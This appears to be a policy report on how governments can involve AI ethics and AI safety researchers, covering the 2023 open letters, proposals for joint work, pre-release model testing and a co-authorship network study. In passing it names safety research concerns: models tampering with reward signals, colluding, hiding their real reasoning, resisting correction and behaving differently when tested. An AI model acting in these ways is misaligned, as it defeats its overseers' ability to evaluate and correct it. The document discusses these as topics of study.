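# Involving AI ethics experts and AI safety researchers in government policy

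## The two research communities and what governments ask of them

Two communities of researchers study what can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI) and advise governments about it. AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI, mostly of systems already in use. AI safety is research on preventing serious accidents, misuse and loss of control, mostly involving more capable systems. Both communities want to protect people from AI, but they disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which dangers governments should address first.

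The disagreement creates a practical difficulty for officials, who must set the agenda for a bill, an inquiry or a summit and decide whom to invite. The agenda could cover present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, unfair management at work and deception. It could also cover extreme risks, meaning possible harms on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Officials usually ask experts to help them make such choices, but here the experts disagree about how to rank the harms and risks, so the choice of experts largely determines the answer. British officials faced this problem in 2023, when they built an international summit around "frontier AI", their name for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*,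 describe a continuing struggle over scarce attention and funding, which they think increasingly affects which risks governments take up or set aside.

### What each community does

AI ethics grew out of studies of particular systems that organisations were already using. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, trace it to research that documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and search engines. They cite a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that a health algorithm in live use referred too few Black patients. The study examined what happened to patients once a health service relied on the software, and a test of the software alone could easily have missed the problem. The field therefore prefers a sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people, organisations and rules around it.

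Judging by the 3,555 papers from both fields that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared, ethics researchers typically study bias in automated decisions, whether people can contest those decisions, software that manages workers, data that companies collect without consent, and environmental harm. They audit deployed systems, interview people and sometimes design studies with the communities concerned. Their two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018.

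AI safety took shape as a field in the mid-2010s. Its first concern, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), was alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. The paper traces the field's intellectual roots to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on whether a machine with general intelligence could threaten humanity's existence. Much safety research therefore uses current models to prepare for systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers ask whether a system will tamper with its reward signal, whether several systems might collude, and whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning it follows. Their methods are mostly technical: experiments on models, mathematics, and attempts to trace the computations inside a network.

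Debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a representative example of AI safety research. It is meant for systems that answer questions too hard for a human supervisor to check. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?*, a second system, often a copy of the first, repeatedly challenges the answer, and the first has to defend it. The supervisor judges only who won, and uses that verdict to correct the first system. The method depends on the hope that people can recognise a well-defended answer even when they could not have assessed the original answer unaided.

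AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and new results often come out as preprints and blog posts. For this reason, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection of safety papers. A civil servant who looks for experts in the proceedings of specialist conferences will quickly find ethics researchers but may miss much of the safety work. One who reads mainly what the AI companies publish is likely to miss much of the ethics work.

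It is harder to establish how the two communities are funded. Part of the safety community has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with available resources, and to longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today. Critics describe a network of overlapping donors, but few actual figures are available. PC Gamer, in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, reported that the Musk Foundation gave about $4.2 million in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks, and was its largest listed donor. One gift to one campaigning group is weak evidence of how a whole research field is funded. Ethics researchers have also drawn company salaries. Margaret Mitchell oversaw ethical AI research at Google and then took a senior ethics post at the AI firm Hugging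 Face, as Reuters noted in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Many in AI ethics believe that the safety community gets a disproportionate share of money and access, but *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that some safety advocates dispute this.

### Where the labels fail

An official cannot cover the subject by inviting one ethicist and one safety researcher, because the names of the two fields are too loose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as terrorism and rogue machines. They defend this as the best definition to adopt, but admit that it does not match current habits. They suspect that many safety researchers would agree with it if asked, though the field often treats work on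 bias as marginal. They care about the definition because a field's boundary affects who counts as an expert in it and who gets a hearing when politicians discuss it.

AI companies' safety frameworks illustrate the narrow usage. They set out which model capabilities would oblige a company to add safeguards or stop. Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for discrimination. The two exceptions they found are NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. So a government that asks for "safety" expertise in the companies' usual sense will probably hear little about, say, a welfare algorithm that treats one ethnic group worse than another.

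Replacing the names with "near-term" and "long-term" also causes problems. Bristow and colleagues point out that discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, so it is not just a short-term problem, and that "near-term" can imply that people who care about it are short-sighted. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, wants to drop "long-term" because many leading experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years.

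Individual researchers do not fit neatly into the two communities either. Häggström, a mathematician, writes mainly on safety but has taught AI ethics and sat on committees about it. When Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, they replaced the two-way split with four areas: technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative. They recruited mostly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which draws people from both fields. The separation is still real. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a strong tendency for researchers to stay within their own field.

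Bristow and colleagues find four real differences behind the stereotypes. The fields come from different academic cultures, and they disagree about how far developers can control the effects of what they build. They also disagree about how likely it is that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous systems that people cannot control. Safety researchers generally believe it will, while ethics researchers generally consider the probability negligible for the foreseeable future. Finally, their values differ, since safety work tends towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics work towards protecting those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Better evidence might narrow the disagreement about probability, but officials cannot settle the difference in values by commissioning more research, because it calls for a political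 decision.

### How the dispute became public

The tension was several years old when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought it to wide public attention. The letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter also called for new regulators, independent audits, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, legal liability for harm, and public funding for technical safety research. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk.

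The first work cited in the letter's first footnote was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They did not welcome the citation. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was a privilege not everybody had. On 31 March the four published a joint reply through the research institute DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and noted that they had proposed the same in 2021. They called the rest fearmongering and hype, and traced it to longtermism. In their view, the letter addressed none of the harms already occurring, namely worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power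 in a few people's hands. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' output.

The charge was partly unfair. The letter warned of machine-made propaganda, and both its watermarking and its liability proposals apply to harms that already occur. It did not mention the people who filter a model's output for low pay or the artists whose work companies took for training, so the critics had a point there. Both groups asked for binding regulation of the same companies, and some of their specific requests coincided, which is more useful for anyone drafting rules to know.

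The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 of them that day. They included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A short preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. In the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center also called it crucial to address the harms that people already felt. The statement itself contained no proposals, so it gave ministers no guidance on what to do.

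The presence of company heads among the signatories strengthened an existing suspicion, described by Bristow and colleagues, that warnings of extinction make a company's product look powerful and can steer regulators away from copyright, surveillance and pay. After the two letters, Häggström observed a surge of complaints that extreme risks were taking attention from present harms, often called the distraction claim. He found few complaints that present harms were taking attention from extreme risks, though he places himself mainly on the safety side and his survey of the literature was informal.

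### Experts, organisations and the people affected

The March reply said the decisions should not rest with academics, whom it described as largely dependent on Silicon Valley's money, although some of its own writers were academics. It called for a say for migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists and gig workers. Officials who saw the dispute as one between two groups of academics would have missed this point, which bears directly on whom a government should consult.

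Ethics researchers, civil society and the people affected by AI are three groups that are easy to confuse, and including one does not include the others. Ethics researchers produce findings about harm. Civil society consists of organisations outside government and business, such as charities, trade unions and rights groups. Some charities carry out their own studies, so civil society overlaps with ethics research, but its organisations also campaign and represent people. The people affected by AI may belong to neither group. A professor who has measured bias in hiring software can tell a committee how large the bias is and how certain the estimate is, but she has no mandate to accept a compromise on behalf of job applicants. A trade union can bargain for its members, though hardly for people who are out of work, and a rights group may defend claimants without having any among its trustees.

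Taking part in AI research does not necessarily give people a say in how AI is used. Bo and colleagues remark that AI developers routinely collect people's judgements of a model's answers to train it, and that this treats the person as a training signal. Thousands of people may contribute to a system this way without anyone asking them whether an employer or a benefits office should use it.

### Four degrees of involvement

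Governments often say they have "engaged" experts and the public, a word that covers very different arrangements. To distinguish them, suppose a social security department plans to use an AI system in deciding disability benefit claims, and a local association of disabled claimants takes an interest.

The least the department can offer is to inform the association. It sends a notice describing the system and its start date, but the notice gives members no way to change the plan.

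In a consultation, the department publishes questions, such as how long it should keep claimants' data and how a letter should explain a refusal, and invites written answers. The association replies, and officials read its reply along with several hundred others, then decide among themselves. If they misunderstand a point, the association may never find out.

The association has a seat at the meeting where officials, the supplier and a few researchers go through the options. When the supplier says that errors are rare, a claimant can ask who they are rare for, and press for a clear answer. But the department wrote the agenda, which includes accuracy, cost and letters of refusal and leaves out whether software should play any part in judging a disability.

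Helping to set the agenda starts earlier, before anyone has chosen the questions. At this stage the association can put that missing item at the top of the list. A safety researcher who also joined then might add another that neither the claimants nor the officials had thought of, such as what the department would do if the supplier updated its model and the new version made mistakes that staff could not detect.

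Groups can be involved to different degrees in the same exercise. The department could let a professor of AI ethics help draft the agenda, consult a disability charity by questionnaire and only inform the claimants, and still truthfully report that it had worked closely with the ethics community. Closer involvement also gives a group an opportunity to influence policy but does not guarantee that it will. Officials may adopt a suggestion made in a written answer and ignore the same suggestion made in a meeting.

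## Arguments for and against joint work on AI policy

Researchers proposed ways to bring the two communities together well before the public dispute of 2023. In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, Baum (2018) suggested that the people he called presentists and futurists should stop debating each other and look for projects that would benefit both. Later authors worked out what such projects might be. Their critics think the search for agreement is a mistake, or even a trap. Who is right depends partly on what keeps the communities apart, because discussion can remove some obstacles but has little effect on others.

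### Five kinds of obstacle

The communities disagree about facts, above all about how capable AI will become and how soon. Meeting cannot settle these questions, since nobody knows the answers, but it can correct mistakes about what other people believe. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) gives an example. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni criticised Nick Bostrom and argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the danger was important and feasible today. A short conversation might have made that clear.

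Even if both communities agreed on the chance of a catastrophe in 2050, their values would still differ. One researcher might want to fix a discriminatory benefits system first, while another might want to work on preventing the catastrophe. A shared report that describes both positions fairly is useful, but it gives neither researcher a reason to change priorities.

Researchers may also disagree about what counts as evidence. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) ask whether failures in today's systems are small-scale versions of future problems, or whether such extrapolation is unwarranted. Two people can accept an experiment's results and still disagree about whether they show anything about future systems. They may also differ on how probable a harm must be before they support far-reaching action, and Stix and Maas expect this difference to be hard to resolve. Bristow and colleagues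 recommend adversarial collaborations, in which opponents work together to identify testable assumptions on which they disagree. Such a collaboration could begin at a single meeting but would take longer to complete.

Meetings are probably most useful for disagreements about remedies. Objections to a draft rule are often specific enough to resolve on the spot, for instance by narrowing a definition. A more general objection is that rules written now may not fit future AI systems. Stix and Maas reply that few researchers seem to hold this view deeply, and that today's policy work may stay useful for longer than people assume. However, some disagreements about remedies stem from disagreements about facts or values, which redrafting will not resolve.

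The last obstacle is distrust and the unequal power behind it. Bristow and colleagues collected grievances from both sides. Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers come from a narrow elite, that some political advisers have conflicts of interest, and that companies that later invested in safety had punished people for raising algorithmic harms. Safety researchers complain that they get insults instead of arguments and that critics unfairly accuse them of a corrupt ideology. Some in AI ethics want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. People can make that sort of concession in a meeting, but they cannot redistribute research money there or give a small charity the access to ministers that a large company has.

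### Dropping the near-term and long-term labels

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that immediate and distant problems are connected because policies, research directions and collaborations formed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. If so, even a researcher who cares only about the distant future has a reason to follow today's arguments about privacy. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh add that people who work on immediate problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning that long-term researchers do.

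A safety researcher could accept the connection and still not change their work. If much larger changes will eventually outweigh the effects of a biased hiring tool, fixing the tool does little for the long run. Stix and Maas reply that present problems affect how vulnerable society will be later, and that surveillance, job automation and military uses of AI may all become more disruptive as systems improve. This gives safety researchers a good reason to help with a surveillance law, but a much weaker one to help with the hiring tool. It also implies that present harms matter mainly for what they lead to, and an ethics researcher may well find that an unattractive basis for working together.

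Prunkl and Whittlestone attack the labels themselves. They argue that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four questions about a piece of research:

- **Capabilities:** does it concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the problems well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it cover harms of every size or give priority to very large ones?

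The answer to each question is a matter of degree, and the answers can combine in ways that the two labels obscure. Today's algorithms might, for example, entrench an inequality that later generations cannot undo. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected such long-term effects of current systems. They wanted researchers to say which question they meant and to state the assumptions behind their priorities.

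Better vocabulary will not end a real conflict, as Prunkl and Whittlestone partly concede. They suspect that the tension between addressing certain harms and addressing extreme ones is a central cause of the division, and a funder with one grant to give still has to choose. They answer that the choice is rarely all or nothing, because some topics have fairly high stakes and are also close enough to current trends for useful research. They aim to help people argue about the right differences, without promising to remove them. For officials, the practical benefit is a more specific agenda. "Effects over ten years of the systems that police forces already use" is a much better agenda item than "long-term risk".

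### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

An incompletely theorised agreement is agreement on a practical measure among people who hold different reasons for it. Legal scholars developed the idea in constitutional law, and Stix and Maas say that such agreements helped to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. Their case for using them in AI policy runs roughly as follows:

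1. Experts influence policy more when they present a united front than when they act as rival factions.
2. AI policy needs action soon, before institutions and public attitudes harden.
3. The communities will not settle their underlying disagreements in that time.
4. Some policies serve the aims of both.
5. They should therefore cooperate on those policies and set the underlying disagreements aside.

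Stix and Maas support the claim about united fronts with three historical episodes. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers turned into a caricature of their field, and they missed a chance to interest politicians in responsible development. Biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed on standards for recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles kept to a few concrete goals and prepared the way for the 1972 treaty. Three chosen cases cannot establish a general rule. The missile scientists also shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked, which went well beyond agreeing on measures, and the two AI communities have no equivalent.

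The claim that some policies serve both sides is easier to defend. Stix and Maas suggest norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. One researcher might support these norms because of crime and misinformation, and another because very advanced systems might eventually be developed openly. They also suggest rules for military AI, measures against disinformation, and limits on hidden tools that authorities could use to steer people's behaviour. One side worries about such tools because of surveillance now, and the other because one generation could use them to impose its values on all later ones.

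Stix and Maas warn that such an agreement may collapse suddenly, because nobody has examined where the partners' reasons diverge. A hasty deal on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to prefer another. The worst outcome, in their view, is a vague agreement that AI developers should behave responsibly, which discourages further argument and produces no action. They therefore want every agreement tied to a specific policy and regard it as a stopgap while the deeper debate continues. They also admit that their case assumes urgency, which a reader may dispute.

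A united front also has a drawback for the government, because a single joint recommendation does not show a minister how far the support extends. Half of that support may disappear when parliament amends the bill. The partners could attach a note giving their separate reasons, though their incompletely theorised agreement would then leave a little less of the reasoning unstated.

### Putting both kinds of risk on one chart

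*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) recommends ordinary risk management, which defines a risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequences. An analyst plots each risk on a chart by likelihood and impact. In the paper's tentative version, runaway AI that ends in human extinction has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias has an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact.

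In risk management, effort should be proportionate to the risk, and managers should consider all their risks together so that their responses are compatible. Sætra and Danaher give the example of a chemicals company that faces spills now and a threat to its whole way of doing business later. Sensible executives prepare for both, but they need not act against every risk at once, since the standard options include tolerating a risk, reducing it, passing it to someone else or ending the activity that causes it.

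It is hard to decide where a risk belongs on the chart. Suppose an official multiplied likelihood by deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to eight thousand. Nobody can measure which likelihood is closer to the truth, but the choice between them could determine which risk gets priority. Discrimination also fits this calculation badly, because being wrongly refused a benefit cannot be counted as a small fraction of a death. Some critics argue that trying to measure risks objectively is itself political, because it favours some perspectives and makes certain fears respectable.

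Sætra and Danaher reply that critics could use the chart to argue that other people overrate extinction and underrate present harms. The two sides might then agree to acknowledge the risk of extinction but tolerate it for now, or find that regulators have time for both problems. This is a reasonable answer to people who distrust the numbers, but a weaker one to people who distrust those supplying them. Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", has said that those who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of people concerned with present harms, and Sætra and Danaher doubt that she would fill in a chart with the other side. They ask both sides to judge the size of a risk separately from the political effects of discussing it.

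The comparison with a company also makes the task look easier than it is. Executives answer to the same owners, but a government must also justify its priorities to people harmed by a biased benefits system, who may gain very little from protection against a distant catastrophe.

### More than two sides

All these proposals assume there are two parties. Bristow and colleagues think this assumption is harmful and conclude that talk of two camps could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and how much control anyone has over the course of technology. Many hold combinations of views that fit neither camp, and security professionals, open-source developers and investors have other positions. Research on political conflict suggests that when people sort themselves into two groups,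 stereotypes grow stronger and people with mixed opinions lose representation.

They recommend that institutions assign different concerns to different teams, that collaborations draw on many disciplines, and that researchers test disputed claims where they can. They also recommend that governments and companies create democratic processes for public input where appropriate, and that individuals say so when they agree with the other side, because an unexpected endorsement is hard to dismiss as loyalty.

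However, power can be unevenly spread even in a field with many schools of thought, since most of the money may be behind one of them. Bender rejects the picture for another reason. In a July 2023 post, which OODA Loop republished in part, she called journalists' talk of a "schism" between safety and ethics ahistorical, since the word implies that the two were once united. She saw people addressing actual harms on one side and people frightened by fantasies of all-powerful machines on the other.

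Bristow and colleagues believe that a minority opposes bridging and that many others would support joint work in return for reasonable concessions, but they give no count. Even if they are right, the minority includes some of the best-known critics of the industry, and an official who left these critics out would lose expertise on present harms.

### Four ways of handling the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify researchers' responses to the tension by how much the researchers engage with the other field and how much they combine the concerns of both. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. This can be useful because a sharp attack may expose whose evidence carries authority and which problems funders consider worth paying for. It can also turn into personal abuse, as when critics impute bad motives to the founders of AI safety, or safety researchers dismiss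 their opponents as deniers of what AI can do.

In nearly all the papers examined, researchers disengage, meaning they do not address the substance of the dispute. This lets them concentrate on concrete results and keep their institutions' funding out of a political fight. But researchers in each field keep their caricature of the other, and an official who consults only one field may adopt that caricature along with the advice.

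In compartmentalised coexistence, two groups share a venue or process but work on separate tracks and do not address their disagreements. A conference might have a fairness panel in the morning and an alignment panel in the afternoon. The arrangement suits organisers, and it allows a broad coalition to approach regulators without first settling deep differences. However, problems that neither track covers may get no attention, and researchers waste time reinventing the other field's methods.

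Critical bridging is joint work on a shared problem in which the participants state their disagreements openly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples are structured debates, jointly designed evaluations, and exercises in which people from both fields try to make the same model misbehave. It aims to let people collaborate without suppressing disagreements that nobody can resolve. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that such work could sometimes weaken a policy that confrontation or independent work would have served better.

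These categories help to sort the earlier proposals. If the parties to an incompletely theorised agreement sign it and discuss it no further, they are practising compartmentalised coexistence. If they record where their reasons diverge and keep discussing those differences, they are much closer to critical bridging. The separate teams for separate concerns that Bristow and colleagues recommend are also a form of compartmentalised coexistence, unless somebody makes the teams work together.

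"Bridging" can mean three things. Bridging communities means creating ties between people and institutions, for example through joint doctoral programmes. Bridging worldviews means trying to reconcile moral and political values. Bridging problems means finding questions that both fields need to answer, such as whether a test measures what its designers claim. Two research groups could answer that question together without attending the same conferences or agreeing about future generations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for bridging problems. They doubt that bridging communities or worldviews is always feasible or desirable, and leave the matter to sociologists and anthropologists.

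### The case against bridging

Separate work preserves a diversity of methods. If a joint programme pushed ethics researchers' audits and safety researchers' experiments towards a common method, each field would probably find less. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recognise this danger, and Stix and Maas consider diversity generally good for a science. The danger is a strong reason not to merge the fields, but a weak reason to refuse a joint project that runs alongside separate ones.

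Pressing the two groups to agree can also hide a real conflict. For example, they may disagree about whether AI companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that people need to run it themselves. Safety researchers tend to worry that criminals will misuse published weights. Ethics researchers ask who controls AI systems and who can afford to use them, and secret weights leave control with a few companies. Both groups might accept a joint statement in favour of "responsible openness", but it would not help a minister decide whether to support publication. Officials would learn more from two short papers with opposing recommendations.

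The objection about power is harder to answer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may invoke the other community's concerns as rhetorical cover while keeping their own methods and priorities. If one side has more money, it can pay for the workshops, write the first draft and add a paragraph on fairness. Ethics researchers may also notice that some proposals for joint work came from people at institutes that studied extreme risks. Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Maas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they published theirs. Their affiliations do not refute their arguments, but do make it reasonable to ask who would set the terms. An official can check whether a project has only borrowed the other community's language by asking what changed in its budget, staff or decisions because of that community.

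Staying apart has drawbacks too. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argue that the feud helped industry lobbyists in Washington, because both camps wanted regulation but spent their energy fighting each other. Members of Congress had by then introduced dozens of AI bills, most of which made little progress. This evidence is suggestive at best, since industry opposition might have stopped the bills even if the two communities had cooperated. Anyone who believes that extreme risks distract from present harms will also doubt that a joint campaign is harmless, because it draws more public attention to extreme risks.

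The arguments against bridging AI ethics and AI safety are therefore strongest against proposals for a single community, set of values or public position. They are weaker against joint work on a defined problem, provided that each side continues its own research and can publish its dissent.

### An example: outside testing before release

Arnold and Toner include third-party auditing among the policies that AI ethics experts and AI safety researchers can each support for their own reasons, and report that people in both communities have called for it. Neither community wants companies to assess their own models. If a government required independent testing of every new general-purpose model before release, an ethics researcher might want published results that reveal any discrimination before an employer or a benefits office relies on the model. A safety researcher might want to discover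 a dangerous ability while few people can use it.

AI ethics experts and AI safety researchers could agree on much more without sharing an opinion about the probability of human extinction. Arnold and Toner described the techniques for measuring AI risks in 2024 as rudimentary and easy for marketing teams to exploit, so both groups had reason to ask for better ones. Arnold and Toner also proposed a public body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

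The plan looks like a sound incompletely theorised agreement. Stix and Maas use a similar scheme, certification "with safety tests X, Y, Z", to show how specific such an agreement should be. Problems start when someone has to specify the actual tests.

If testers have eight weeks to evaluate a model, a safety researcher might want to spend most of that time finding out whether it can help someone build a weapon, resist correction or behave differently when it detects a test. An ethics researcher might want to know whether it treats job applicants differently based on their names, how well it serves speakers of less common languages, and whether the developer had permission to use its training data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar division in published work on evaluation, where ethics papers focus on fairness and equitable outcomes, and safety papers on robustness, misuse and uncontrollable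 capabilities.

All five obstacles apply here too. Someone who thinks loss of control is practically impossible will see weeks of testing for it as a waste. Someone who gives priority to the people who are worst off may want the hiring test even if the other dangers are real. The two researchers may also disagree about what a laboratory result proves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote Ibrahim and colleagues, who argue that evaluations can measure what a model does but not its impact on people's perceptions and behaviour. This is a serious limitation for an ethics researcher, who wants to see a system in use. The words "before release" may therefore suit the safety researcher better, and the ethics researcher may ask for a second inspection after six months of use.

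A safety researcher and an ethics researcher may also disagree about what should follow a bad test result. The safety researcher might want to block the release, while the ethics researcher might prefer to forbid particular uses and give people who are harmed a right to compensation. Correcting one fault can also make another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research by Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Both researchers will care who appoints the testers, since a team drawn entirely from one community will probably find mainly the problems that community knows how to look for.

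The government could give each community four weeks and its own list. That would be quick and would guarantee both a place, but nobody would examine how the safeguards interact. A joint team could do so, for instance by checking whether a filter against dangerous requests also refuses harmless ones written in a minority dialect. It could also make each side state in advance which results would justify a delay. If the members still disagreed about how to divide the eight weeks, they could set out the options and their consequences for a minister or parliament to decide.

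## What publication records, interviews and surveys show about the distance between the communities

An official who wants a joint testing team, or any panel that draws on both communities, needs to know how far apart AI ethics and AI safety researchers are. Researchers have tried to find out by counting co-authorships, checking whether papers in one field discuss the other, and studying or questioning the people involved. The counts show a real separation, but it is less complete than the headline figure suggests.

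### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general and five cover language technology. The other three are AIES and FAccT, the two ethics conferences, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller narrowed the collection in two steps:

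1. **Keywords.** They drew up 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one term.
2. **Language model.** They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge from the title and abstract whether each paper was mainly about AI ethics or AI safety. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

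The second step was necessary because the keywords matched too many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers, the ethics terms caught 80% of the real ethics papers but had a false-positive rate of 56%. The language model did much better. When two people checked 120 of its decisions, one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

Next, Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms by the number of all matching terms. A score of 1 meant the paper was pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together. They left out authors with only one paper, who would have made the network too sparse to analyse, and 4,564 authors remained.

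Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Suppose three safety researchers have all written papers with one another, making three links, and one ethics researcher has written papers with two other ethics researchers, making two more. A sixth link joins a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Five of the six links are within a group, so homophily is 5/6, or about 83%.

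Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same field. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been roughly half, since the two fields are of similar size in the collection. To test whether chance could explain the result, they ran two kinds of simulation, 1,000 times each. In the first, they kept the links but randomly reassigned the field labels. In the second, they kept each author's number of links but shuffled the co-authors. A share as high as 83.1% almost never occurred in either.

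### Half of the authors are mixed

The published count of authors complicates this result. Of the 4,564 people in the network, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics, and 2,328, or 51%, were mixed. Homophily depends heavily on how the calculation treats these people. Add a seventh researcher to the small network, who has written with two people on each side:

| Treatment of the seventh researcher | Links within a group | Homophily |
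|---|---|---|
| Leave her out | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Make her a group of her own | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Assign her to safety | 7 of 10 | 70% |

Roytburg and Miller do not state which treatment they chose, but it can be inferred from their figures. They report that 73.5% of links involving safety researchers stay within the field, as do 68.2% of those involving ethics researchers. These figures combine to exactly 83.1% if every link joins safety to safety, ethics to ethics or safety to ethics, with no separate mixed group.

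Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to the field that supplied more of that person's terms. They cannot simply have left mixed authors out, because a network of pure authors would contain no links between the fields and homophily would be 100%. When a pure safety author and a pure ethics author write a paper together, it counts towards both their labels, so any safety term in it makes the ethics author mixed and any ethics term makes the safety author mixed.

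If so, 83.1% is the share of links between people who lean towards the same field. Roytburg and Miller describe these collaborations as joining authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which does not fit a network where half the authors are mixed. The labelling also raises the figure, because two people who write all their papers together always get the same label, so their link counts as within a field whatever they write about. Randomly reassigning the labels does not correct for this.

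Roytburg and Miller also drew a network that links any two papers sharing an author. This network avoids the labelling problem because each paper's label comes from its own words. Homophily was lower, at 71.2%. More than half of the links involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper, compared with about two-thirds if the labels had been random. Many people evidently write in both fields, but less often than they would if the boundary did not matter.

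The keywords probably exaggerate how many people are mixed. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "human feedback", so a study of biased hiring software can match a safety term even if it has nothing to do with loss of control. Authors with more papers also have more chances to match one. About 9% of authors with a single paper were mixed, compared with 51% of those with two or more.

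Roytburg and Miller also use the label "safety" broadly. Their instructions to the language model included a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of a safety paper. Someone who works on that may have no opinion about human extinction. Many people who do have one publish mainly in preprints and blog posts, which the study left out. The network therefore represents conference researchers on neighbouring topics better than the two sides of the public dispute.

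### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, Ben is on the chain from Ana to Carla. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 228 of 4,564, were on 88.1% of these chains, and the best-connected 1% were on 58.0%. The paper's abstract describes the 5% as papers, but the table behind the result counts authors.

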